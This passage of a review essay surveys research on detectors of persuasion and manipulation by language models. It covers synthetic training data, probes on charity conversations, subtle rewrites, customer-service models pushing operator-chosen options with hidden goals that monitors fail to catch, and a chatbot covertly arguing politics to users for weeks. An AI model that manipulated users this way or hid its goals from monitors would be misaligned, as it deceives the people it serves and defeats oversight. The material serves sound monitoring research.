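General language models can do a similar job without synthetic training data. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested four of them zero-shot on 536 human-written news articles, looking for six broad strategies that included attacks on reputation, distraction and manipulative wording. The models' average F1 against the human labels was 0.664 when they answered yes or no directly, and 0.722 when they wrote an analysis of each strategy before giving a score. A long article may well contain several of these strategies, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the figures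 at least describe decisions about individual texts. Ji and colleagues published no comparable test of a zero-shot model on human text, so it is unclear whether training on synthetic debates made their detector any more accurate on such text.

### Predicting which arguments persuade

Ji and colleagues tested whether the detector's scores help predict which human arguments people find persuasive, as they might if the scores contain real information about those arguments. On five collections of human arguments, they trained BERT to predict each argument's persuasiveness from its text, then trained it again with the four strategy scores as extra input.

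The scores helped a little. When the training and test arguments came from the same collection, the average correlation with human judgements rose from 0.51 to 0.54. When the team trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, it rose from 0.27 to 0.30. The largest gain, from 0.263 to 0.337, came from training and testing within one collection, with only 120 test arguments. When the team trained on the other four collections and tested on that one, the correlation was 0.052 without the scores and 0.053 with them.

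These collections also measure persuasiveness indirectly, and none records whether readers changed their minds. In two of them, readers said whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech, and in another they rated how easy an argument was to interpret.

Strategies may be a weak guide to persuasion, so the small gain doesn't necessarily mean that synthetic training failed. Labruna and colleagues had five language models score the strategies in pairs of ChangeMyView replies where only one reply had changed the poster's mind. A small network trained on these scores picked the successful reply 61% to 65% of the time. The best version of a simpler method, which asked the same models for one overall persuasiveness score, was only 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate, depending on the model.

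### Probes tested on charity conversations

The charity conversations in *Persuasion for Good* provide a test of a different kind of detector, the linear probes that Jaipersaud and colleagues trained on a model's internal activity. One of these probes predicts whether persuasion succeeded. It doesn't detect manipulation or rhetorical strategies, but it too was trained on machine-written text and tested on human text.

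The probe scored each charity conversation turn by turn. Its AUROC was highest around turns 8, 10 and 12 of conversations that average 20 turns, and lower near the beginning and end. On machine-written conversations, it did poorly until the last turns, when it improved sharply.

This is because people often decide halfway through a conversation. In one conversation, the listener showed willingness to give by turn 10, and the rest, which was about how to pay, how much to give and saying goodbye, made the probe less accurate. In another, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again when the two wished each other a good day, apparently because the probe scored politeness as agreement.

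Jaipersaud and colleagues present this timing as a difference between human and machine-written persuasion. They measured it on DailyPersuasion, a separate collection of GPT-written conversations in which the listener usually stays sceptical until the last turn or two. The probe's training conversations follow a similar pattern because the researchers' template fixes the turn on which the listener decides, which is the last turn in the published examples. One listener is told to show no sign of acceptance or rejection before its fourth and final reply. The probe therefore probably saw few conversations that continued after a decision. That can't be the only reason it did worse on the later turns of human conversations, because Llama also did worse there when the researchers simply prompted it. But a developer could easily add conversations that continue after a decision by letting simulated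 listeners decide early.

Nobody running a monitor knows in advance which turn will contain the decision, so the score at the best turn overstates how well the probe would work in use. The probe's best score was also nearly identical to the score from asking the underlying model, Llama-3.2-3B, whether the persuasion had succeeded. The probe's main advantage on human conversations was therefore speed.

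The test set also included conversations written by GPT-4.1. Jaipersaud and colleagues thought it had too few failed persuasion attempts, so they showed the model some real ones and had it write more. Their appendix gives the prompt for the charity conversations and describes the additions as part of the evaluation data. The final test set had 232 successful and 169 unsuccessful conversations, but they don't report how many of the unsuccessful ones GPT-4.1 wrote.

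The paper describes the 401 conversations as coming from the annotated part of *Persuasion for Good*. If this refers to the dataset's 300 annotated conversations, a rough guess is that at least 101 were added, which would be at least 60% of the unsuccessful conversations.

Such a mixture could change the score considerably. AUROC averages over every pair of one successful and one unsuccessful conversation. If a share *w* of the unsuccessful ones is machine-written, then

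AUROC = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *M*

where *H* is the score using only the human failures and *M* the score using only the machine-written ones. Suppose *w* is 0.6, *H* is 0.70 and *M* is 0.95. The reported AUROC would be 0.85, although the probe would reach only 0.70 on conversations between people.

*M* is probably higher than *H*, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to write failures and may have made them clearer than real ones. Real refusals can be very hard to recognise. One listener praised the charity, gave nothing and said she wanted to look at its website with her daughter and donate there. *M* could instead be lower than *H* if GPT-4.1's refusals were so polite that the probe classified them as agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues could show which is true by publishing the score without the additions.

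The researchers didn't test their probe for rhetorical strategies against human labels. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed poorly on the strategies in the charity conversations, with a kappa of 0.33, so the researchers compared the probe with GPT-4.1 Nano instead. The overall mix of strategies the probe detected was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than the mix they got by prompting Llama. This comparison measures agreement between models, so it doesn't show how often the probe is right about a human speaker.

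### Imitating human propaganda

A developer can try to narrow the distribution gap by making synthetic text more like human text. Huang and McKeown (2022) did this for disinformation (news articles with false claims) in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*. Their generator, BART, is far weaker than current models, but their experiments separate several causes that later studies do not.

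They began by studying about 40 false articles written by people. More than half of these mixed a few false claims with mostly correct information, and about a third used propaganda techniques. Articles from earlier generators were false almost throughout and contained no deliberate propaganda.

The new method started from a genuine news article. One program found the article's most important sentence, and BART replaced it with a plausible alternative. Another model checked that the original sentence didn't already imply the new one, since merely rewording a true sentence wouldn't produce disinformation. The method then added an invented quotation from an authority to some articles and loaded language to others. BART had learned to write the loaded language from Da San Martino and colleagues' annotated propaganda. Crowd workers then checked that the new claims were false. The resulting dataset,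 PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine.

Huang and McKeown trained two detectors on PropaNews and tested them on human-written articles from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. The detectors scored 3.62 to 7.69 points higher than when they were trained on the best earlier synthetic data. Huang and McKeown call these scores F1 in the abstract but AUC, another name for AUROC, in the caption of the results table.

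| Training data | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, Grover | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier synthetic data | 57.65 | 52.77 | 48.42 | 50.47 |
| New method, without human checks | 60.39 | 55.23 | 51.52 | 52.39 |
| PropaNews without propaganda techniques | 61.83 | 52.82 | 52.77 | 50.93 |
| PropaNews | 65.34 | 60.43 | 53.03 | 54.09 |

The headline gains come from comparing the new method's human-checked data with unchecked data from earlier methods. Without the human checks, the new method's lead shrinks to between 1.9 and 3.1 points. The propaganda techniques added between 0.3 and 7.6 points, depending on the detector and the test. Imitating human methods therefore seems to help, but a good part of the headline gains comes from the human checking.

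The absolute scores are low. The best detector reached 65 on PolitiFact and 54 on Snopes, and random guessing would get 50 if these scores are AUROCs. A detector that reads only the article can't look up whether a claim is true, so it has to rely on style and general knowledge.

A detector trained on data from one earlier method, which generated whole false articles, scored only 42 on Snopes. This may be partly because it learned to recognise machine prose. The false articles in that data were machine-written and the genuine ones were human, so a detector could separate them by authorship, and would then tend to accept false articles written by people. PropaNews weakens this shortcut by keeping most of each human article, but doesn't remove it, because machine-written sentences still appear only in the false half. The shortcut can't explain everything, because the score was about as low,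 at 40, when the earlier method replaced just one sentence of each genuine article.

### From human text to machine text

Researchers can also train a detector on human writing and apply it to text written by language models. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained a propaganda detector on 844 human-written news articles from existing collections. They then had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write articles on the same 1,000 claims, once as propaganda and once not.

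The detector flagged 99% of the propaganda articles from GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of those from Llama. It also flagged 24.5% of the Mistral articles that were not supposed to be propaganda, 14.4% of those from Llama and none from GPT-4o. These figures alone don't show how often the detector was wrong, because a model may not have followed its instructions.

Jose and colleagues therefore had three experts label 200 of Llama's articles. The detector agreed very closely with each expert (kappa between 0.86 and 0.97). Many of the "propaganda" articles by Llama that the detector didn't flag were probably not propaganda in the experts' view either.

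A second set of detectors looked for six individual techniques in the text. Agreement with the experts was lower on these techniques than on whether an article was propaganda. It was substantial for loaded language, moderate for flag-waving, appeals to fear, name-calling and exaggeration, and so low for casting doubt that the researchers dropped that technique.

Together with the weak scores for PropaNews, this might suggest that transfer works only from human text to machine text. A plausible reason is that human writing is more varied, so it may include something like a model's tidy prose, while model-written training data contains little that resembles an angry forum post.

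But the tasks are too different to prove it. Jose and colleagues instructed their models to write in the style of propaganda, which makes the style obvious. Huang and McKeown's detectors had to find false claims hidden in otherwise normal news. Ji and colleagues' debate results show that a detector trained on machine-written arguments can work almost as well on human speech when the task and setting stay similar.

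### The ordinary cost of a new setting

Detectors trained on human text also lose accuracy on a new kind of human text. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, measured this loss using ChangeMyView and oral arguments at the US Supreme Court. Their classifiers sorted texts into successful persuasion, unsuccessful persuasion and neutral text, so they predicted whether persuasion worked and did not detect techniques or manipulation.

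| Training data | F1 on ChangeMyView | F1 on the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 0.570 | 0.311 |
| Supreme Court | 0.172 | 0.689 |

These losses are large. The three categories were equally common, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.33. If the published F1 is an average over the categories, a classifier that gave every text the same label would score 0.167. The classifier trained on the Supreme Court data scored 0.172 on ChangeMyView, so it may have given almost every text the same label.

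The two settings were very different. Supreme Court arguments are much longer than Reddit comments, and the classifier could read only the first 512 tokens of each. Success on ChangeMyView meant that the original poster changed their mind, while success at the Supreme Court meant that the speaker's side won the case, which may have had little to do with that speech.

Sudharsan and Pacheco recovered part of the loss by marking which segments of a text were claims and which were premises. This raised F1 from 0.311 to 0.377 in one direction and from 0.172 to 0.197 in the other. The structure of an argument seems to carry over better than its vocabulary, which gives some support for training detectors on general strategies.

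Next to these figures, the fall from 0.65 to 0.60 in Ji and colleagues' average correlation looks small. But moving from simulated political debates to real ones is a much smaller change than moving from Reddit to a courtroom, so the comparison doesn't show that detectors trained on synthetic text generalize better than those trained on human text. The weak results on charity appeals could likewise come from the synthetic training text, the change of setting or the mismatched labels.

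Separating these effects requires training one detector on synthetic text and another on human text, then testing both on the same unfamiliar human texts. In a similar experiment, Huang and McKeown trained one detector on human-written articles from Snopes and others on increasing amounts of their synthetic articles, then tested them all on PolitiFact. Scores rose with more synthetic data up to about five times the original amount, then levelled off clearly below those of the detector trained on Snopes.

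In that case, training on synthetic text worked less well than training on human text, even with a larger quantity of it. The comparison somewhat favours the human data, because Snopes and PolitiFact check similar kinds of stories, while the synthetic articles came from general news coverage. A fairer version would use human training articles that were as far from PolitiFact in subject and date as the synthetic ones. If it also used a current model to generate the synthetic articles, it would show how much of the gap has closed since 2022.

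## Does it work on subtler or stronger model persuasion?

A detector trained on one model's arguments will eventually be run on another model's, which may be subtler or stronger. Subtler persuasion contains less of the wording that reveals it as persuasion, while stronger persuasion changes more minds. Persuasion can have either quality without the other. A hint dropped into a chat about holidays is subtle and may achieve nothing, while a long list of statistics is easy to notice and can be very persuasive.

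### Subtle rewrites

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark called Persuaficial to compare how easily detectors find human and machine-written persuasion. The human texts, all already labelled as persuasive, were news paragraphs in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, posts on X by diplomats and government bodies, and arguments from ChangeMyView. Four language models then paraphrased each text, rewrote it with subtler persuasion, rewrote it with more intense persuasion, and wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts, 24,000 of them in English.

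The same four models then judged, zero-shot, whether each text contained persuasion. The definition of persuasion was broad, covering attacks on reputation, calls to action and even justifying a claim, so the experiment does not test manipulation detection. Each test mixed equal numbers of persuasive and non-persuasive texts, usually 500 of each.

The average F1 in English was 0.67% lower on paraphrases than on human persuasion, and 20.42% lower on subtle rewrites. It was 5.33% higher on intensified rewrites and 9.75% higher on freely written texts. These are relative differences, not percentage points. The table gives the F1 scores for English news.

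| Detector | Human text | Paraphrase | Subtle rewrite | Intensified rewrite | Freely written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.812 |

On subtle rewrites, F1 fell by 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini but only 14% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of the difference is that Gemini flags more of everything. The non-persuasive texts were the same in every condition, so each detector's false alarms were too, and its F1 could change only with the share of persuasive texts it caught. If a detector catches a share *r* of the persuasive texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

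F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*)

Gemini's F1 on freely written news texts was 0.8117 whichever model had written them, most likely because it caught them all. If so, *r* is 1 and *f* is 0.46, and the formula can use that *f* to give *r* for the other conditions. The same method gives rough estimates for all four detectors.

| Detector | Non-persuasive texts flagged | Human persuasion flagged | Subtle rewrites flagged |
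|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

On human text, the four detectors are about equally good at telling persuasive paragraphs from the rest, with a gap of 43 to 49 points between the first two columns. On subtle rewrites, the gap shrinks to 8 or 9 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama, which is little better than flagging at random. Gemma and Gemini keep a gap of 25 to 30 points, but Gemini flags almost half of the non-persuasive paragraphs.

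The instructions probably made the losses larger, because they told the detectors to answer no unless they were fully sure. A detector that gives a score would let the user lower the threshold when subtle persuasion is likely.

F1 also fell on subtle rewrites of the diplomatic posts, by 11% to 34% depending on the detector. In the five other languages, it fell by 34% to 43% for GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama, and by 9% to 17% for Gemma and Gemini. The losses on ChangeMyView were smaller but are not very informative because, judging by the formula, the detectors probably flagged 80% to 95% of the non-persuasive texts there as persuasive.

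Some of the subtle rewrites may also have removed the persuasion instead of hiding it. Two annotators checked 400 English texts, and both judged about 98% of them to be persuasive and faithful to the instructions. But the annotators knew what each text was supposed to do, and Modzelewski and colleagues didn't publish a separate figure for the subtle rewrites.

A model doesn't need to be large to write subtly. News rewritten by Gemma, which has 27 billion parameters, was the hardest for GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered its F1 by 53%. News rewritten by Llama, which has 70 billion parameters, lowered it by 40%.

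### What changes in the wording

Modzelewski and colleagues also measured 196 linguistic features in 1,500 English texts and their machine-written versions. They reported each difference as a paired Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.94 means the machine version scored higher in about 83% of the pairs. The table shows the results for texts by GPT-4.1 Mini. Content words are words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, unlike "the" and "of".

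| Feature, relative to text length | Paraphrase | Subtle rewrite | Intensified rewrite | Freely written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct content words | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Distinct words, ignoring grammatical endings | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| All content words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Repeated words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

The figures for subtle rewrites are almost identical to those for paraphrases, so these features identify machine prose rather than subtle persuasion. They are unreliable even for that, since Dönmez and colleagues found that older models used a less varied vocabulary than people.

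Other differences depended more on the instructions. Subtle rewrites used "might" more often and had more plain statements in place of exclamations and rhetorical questions. Intensified rewrites had more comparatives and superlatives. Freely written texts by Llama, Gemini and Gemma contained many more commands than the human originals (*d* between 0.89 and 1.25), which helps explain why the detectors found them so easily.

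### What this means for trained detectors

None of the four detectors was trained on synthetic persuasion, so Persuaficial doesn't measure how well Ji and colleagues' detector of rhetorical strategies, or one like it, would work on subtle text. There is reason to expect it to work poorly, because the checking agent in Ji and colleagues' debates probably left few subtle examples in the training data.

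Subtler wording would probably lower the scores of some strategies more than others. An attack on a nurse is empirical evidence however calmly a speaker mentions it, so a subtle rewrite should keep most of its empirical score. An emotional appeal depends more on wording. If a rewrite turns "you do not care what happens to them" into "some residents might feel overlooked", the emotional score would probably fall, and arguably should, because the appeal is weaker. Detecting manipulation is harder than scoring emotional appeal, because the softer sentence may still be meant to make the councillors feel guilty.

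A developer could add subtle rewrites to the training data. Persuaficial contains thousands of them, paired with human originals. But its labels cover persuasion in general, so someone would have to label the rewrites for manipulation or for each strategy.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion by language models suggest that factual claims matter more than emotional wording. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them, each following one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinion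 less than those told only to be persuasive.

Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce more persuasion, about 0.3 points per additional claim. The average correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions, the margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

The additional claims were less often true. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help persuasion, since a Llama model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

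A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. The researchers estimated that using ten times more computing power in initial training would add 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9. That is at least as high as the older GPT-4o's effect, so a developer can't assume that a small model is a weak persuader.

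Newer models have since been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test of charitable giving, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

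The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the replies were also shorter and slower. But the number of claims predicted persuasion well across human and machine persuaders, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

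The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. Their listeners were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

### A calm case with false numbers

Suppose a chatbot defends the night bus in these invented words:

> The bus carried 41,000 passengers last year, and 38% of them worked at the hospital. A neighbouring town cut its night service in 2022. Staff absences rose by 9%, and the hospital spent £210,000 on taxis. Cutting this route would probably cost more than it saves.

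A good detector of rhetorical strategies would give this a very high empirical score, a high causal score, and emotional and moral scores near zero. If all the numbers in the text were false, the scores would be the same and would still describe the rhetoric correctly.

The empirical score also wouldn't measure how much evidence the chatbot used. Ji and colleagues' labels record GPT-4o's confidence that an argument used a strategy, so an argument with one clear statistic can reach the top of the scale. A reply with ten statistics can't score higher, though it might persuade far more people. The detector was also trained on short arguments, so its training data included few replies as long as those that beat the debaters.

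A manipulation detector that learned to look for loaded language, threats and guilt would probably classify this text as harmless, but one that treated any dense factual argument as suspicious would also flag what honest experts write.

Checking the claims requires a different tool. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy ratings from a model with web search correlated at 0.84 with the professionals' ratings. A developer could combine such a system with a strategy detector to help find the arguments that rest on evidence.

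Persuasive text can hide weak arguments as well as false claims. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had 13 students and nine systems built on language models take part in 192 political debates. When crowd workers compared excerpts, all nine systems ranked above every student. When formal rules decided the winner from what each side had claimed, conceded or withdrawn, the systems ranked much lower and the students were competitive. The students were not expert debaters, and a language model classified the moves under the formal rules, so the formal ranking isn't a pure measure of logic. But it suggests that a model can sound convincing without defending its position well, and the four strategy scores don't measure that difference.

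### From weaker models to stronger ones

The most direct way to test whether a detector works on stronger models would be to train it on persuasion by a weak model and test it on persuasion by a stronger one. No one seems to have published such a test on debates or political persuasion. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies manipulation in customer service, not rhetorical strategies.

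In each scenario, a customer chooses between two options and mentions a personal circumstance, such as being short of money. The researchers first recorded which option the model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other one. For example, a model that had always recommended a $420 refund began recommending a $150 travel voucher, citing the customer's tight budget. The detector had to distinguish replies that used the customer's circumstances to push the option from replies that promoted it in other ways.

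Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on 5,252 replies from nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, took the customer's message and the reply as input. It correctly classified about 79% to 83% of replies to new scenarios from the model families it had trained on, and about 85% of replies from GPT and Gemini models it had not trained on. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was probably higher on the unseen models because their replies were easier to classify, but there is no sign that the detector relied on patterns specific to the models in its training data.

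The detector also did much better than current general models used zero-shot. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash averaged about 62% on a somewhat different mix of replies. Contro and colleagues' small classifiers, by contrast, did worse than a general model at recognising manipulation overall, perhaps because they had so little training data. When Jiang and colleagues cut their training set to 824 replies, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.61, not far above chance.

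GPT-6.1-sol, the most advanced GPT model tested, almost never promoted the operator's option and produced only 20 usable replies, too few to test the detector. The researchers also didn't measure whether any customer would have followed the advice. Their results show that detection can carry over to newer models, but don't show whether it carries over to more persuasive ones.

The labels came from two language models, and the tests used only replies on which both agreed. Where two human annotators agreed, the machine labels closely matched theirs (kappa 0.89). But leaving out disputed replies makes the task easier than real monitoring.

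Evidence is mixed on whether detectors of machine-written text, which judge authorship rather than manipulation, work on models they weren't trained on. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recognised text from modern open models about as well as classifiers trained on those models. It attributes this to the usual methods of choosing each next word, which exclude some words that people choose. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), by contrast, reports that its detectors generalised poorly to unseen models because they had learned the style of particular ones. Whether a detector works on a new model seems to depend on whether it has learned something the models share.

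### New tactics and hidden goals

In the customer-service study, detector performance fell more when the kind of manipulation was new than when the model was new. When the researchers trained on three of the four personal circumstances and tested on the remaining one, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Models tended to use a different tactic for each circumstance. For example, they offered emotional relief to anxious customers and presented costs as savings or investments to those short of money. A stronger model might therefore evade a detector by finding new tactics, even if its style was familiar.

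When the researchers told some models to conceal their objective and write like a neutral adviser, the detector still separated exploitative replies from other promotional ones with an AUROC of about 0.90. This may not conflict with the large losses on Persuaficial's subtle rewrites, because the test counted a reply as exploitative only if both labelling models had classified it that way. Exploitative replies too subtle for them to detect were either left out or counted as harmless. Telling a model to hide its goal also did not necessarily soften its tactics.

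Another set of detectors classified whether a reply promoted an option because the operator had ordered it. With open goals, the AUROC was 0.94 on GPT and Gemini models. With hidden goals, it fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Two people who judged 50 replies with hidden goals were right 56% and 66% of the time.

Adding examples with hidden goals to the training data while keeping its size fixed raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.84. In a related test on the open models, training on other ways of hiding a goal also helped, even when the detector had never seen the method used in the test. This is the best evidence that developers should include several forms of subtlety in synthetic training data, though it concerns who set the goal rather than whether the reply was manipulative.

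### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Persuasion that is hard to detect may also achieve less. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks of normal use, changed its instructions for a randomly chosen group. For the next eight weeks, that group's chatbot argued against each voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

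The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

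The chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received the argument because of the changed instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

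Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make its efforts easier to detect.

The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. In the 2026 contest between models and human experts, the models' effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. The covert chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company might do better by training a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. An effect of 1 point, if it is real, could still decide a close election.

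Persuasion that a detector misses may still be harmful. A long, calm argument full of false statistics, for example, might escape a detector of manipulative wording yet be very persuasive. The covert messages were brief as well as subtle. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. To find out whether subtlety itself weakens persuasion, researchers would have to keep the length and number of claims the same and vary only how openly the chatbot argued.

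## Does manipulative wording show that someone is being manipulated?

Manipulative wording is only weak evidence that someone is being manipulated. Whether a text manipulates its reader depends partly on facts outside the text, such as whether a claim is true and what the speaker stands to gain. In several experiments, chatbots that used more manipulative tactics had little or no more influence on people than chatbots that used fewer.

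### A true alarm and a calm invention

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and her children have headaches. The chatbot replies (both replies here are made up for illustration):

> Get everyone out of the house now. You can't see or smell carbon monoxide, and it could kill your children before morning.

Every statement is true, and the fear fits the danger. A calmer reply that suggested opening a window would be worse. Another user asks how to avoid winter colds:

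> In a trial of 2,400 adults, people who took this supplement had 31% fewer colds. It costs about £9 a month, so it may be worth trying.

No such trial took place.

A detector of emotional language might score the first reply 0.9 and the second 0.05. If a developer treats any score above 0.5 as a sign of manipulation, the detector wrongly flags the warning and misses the deception. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the second reply also catches the first. Both scores accurately measure how emotional the language is, but it is a mistake to read them as measures of manipulation.

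Ji and colleagues describe their four rhetorical strategies as "orthogonal to veracity", meaning independent of truth, and note that even fabricated empirical claims can make misleading information more credible.

One possible remedy is to give the detector the facts of the situation along with the text. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) had people rate how justified an emotional appeal was in its context, for 1,176 argument-context pairs. Language models had altered some of the contexts, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet, so the same appeal could have strong or weak support.

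The overall ratings were most closely associated with whether the strength of the appeal matched the severity of the situation and whether the appeal was socially acceptable. Raters did not necessarily consider stronger appeals less justified, which is a problem for any detector that treats intensity as a warning sign. Even with the same context as the raters, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave ratings that correlated only weakly with the human ones.

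### Do manipulative cues change minds?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of whether manipulative wording correlates with influence. Their nine experiments, published in March 2026, had 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement and recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of flip cards about it, and recorded their view again.

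The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. With "explicit steering", they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. With "non-explicit steering", they specified no cues and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They compared the model with written flip cards, which also favoured one side.

A language model then judged every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight cues:

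- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception

The table shows the share of replies with at least one cue and how people's views on policy changed. A view counts as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as reversed if an opponent crossed the midpoint. The percentages for people's views come from the study's published counts.

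| Condition | Replies with a cue | Views strengthened | Views reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 56% | 49% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 55% | 46% |
| Flip cards | none scored | 47% | 31% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but hardly changed the results. Neither difference in results between the two chatbots was statistically significant. The margin of error on the 3-point gap in reversed views is about 6 points, so the extra cues could have had a modest effect, though one much smaller than the difference in wording.

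The results for the other two subjects, health supplements and investments, complicate this. Explicit steering reversed 55% of opposing preferences about supplements, compared with 41% for non-explicit steering and 46% for the flip cards. It also strengthened more investment choices (49% against 42%). Manipulative cues may work better on those subjects, but the judge scored only the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much the wording differed in the others.

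Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their views more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more. A chatbot may appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting, so these correlations don't show that fear and guilt backfire. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

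### How reliable were the cue scores?

The judge's definition of an appeal to fear required the speaker to exaggerate or invent a danger. A judge that applied this definition correctly would not flag the carbon monoxide warning. But that requires accurate information about how dangerous carbon monoxide is, and with less familiar risks the judge might not be able to distinguish exaggeration from fact.

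On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder replies agreed slightly more with the judge than with lay readers, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay readers have. But the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is weak support for that suggestion. Low agreement is expected on a set chosen for its difficulty, but a monitor most needs help with difficult cases.

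### The same model with simulated people

Akbulut and colleagues also generated synthetic policy dialogues in which a second language model played the participant. They gave this model one of four personas, each combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance to the chatbot's suggestions. They added a control that the human experiments lacked, in which the chatbot had no side to promote and helped the simulated participant decide.

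| Condition | Replies with a cue, human participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Helping the person decide | not tested | 1.9% |

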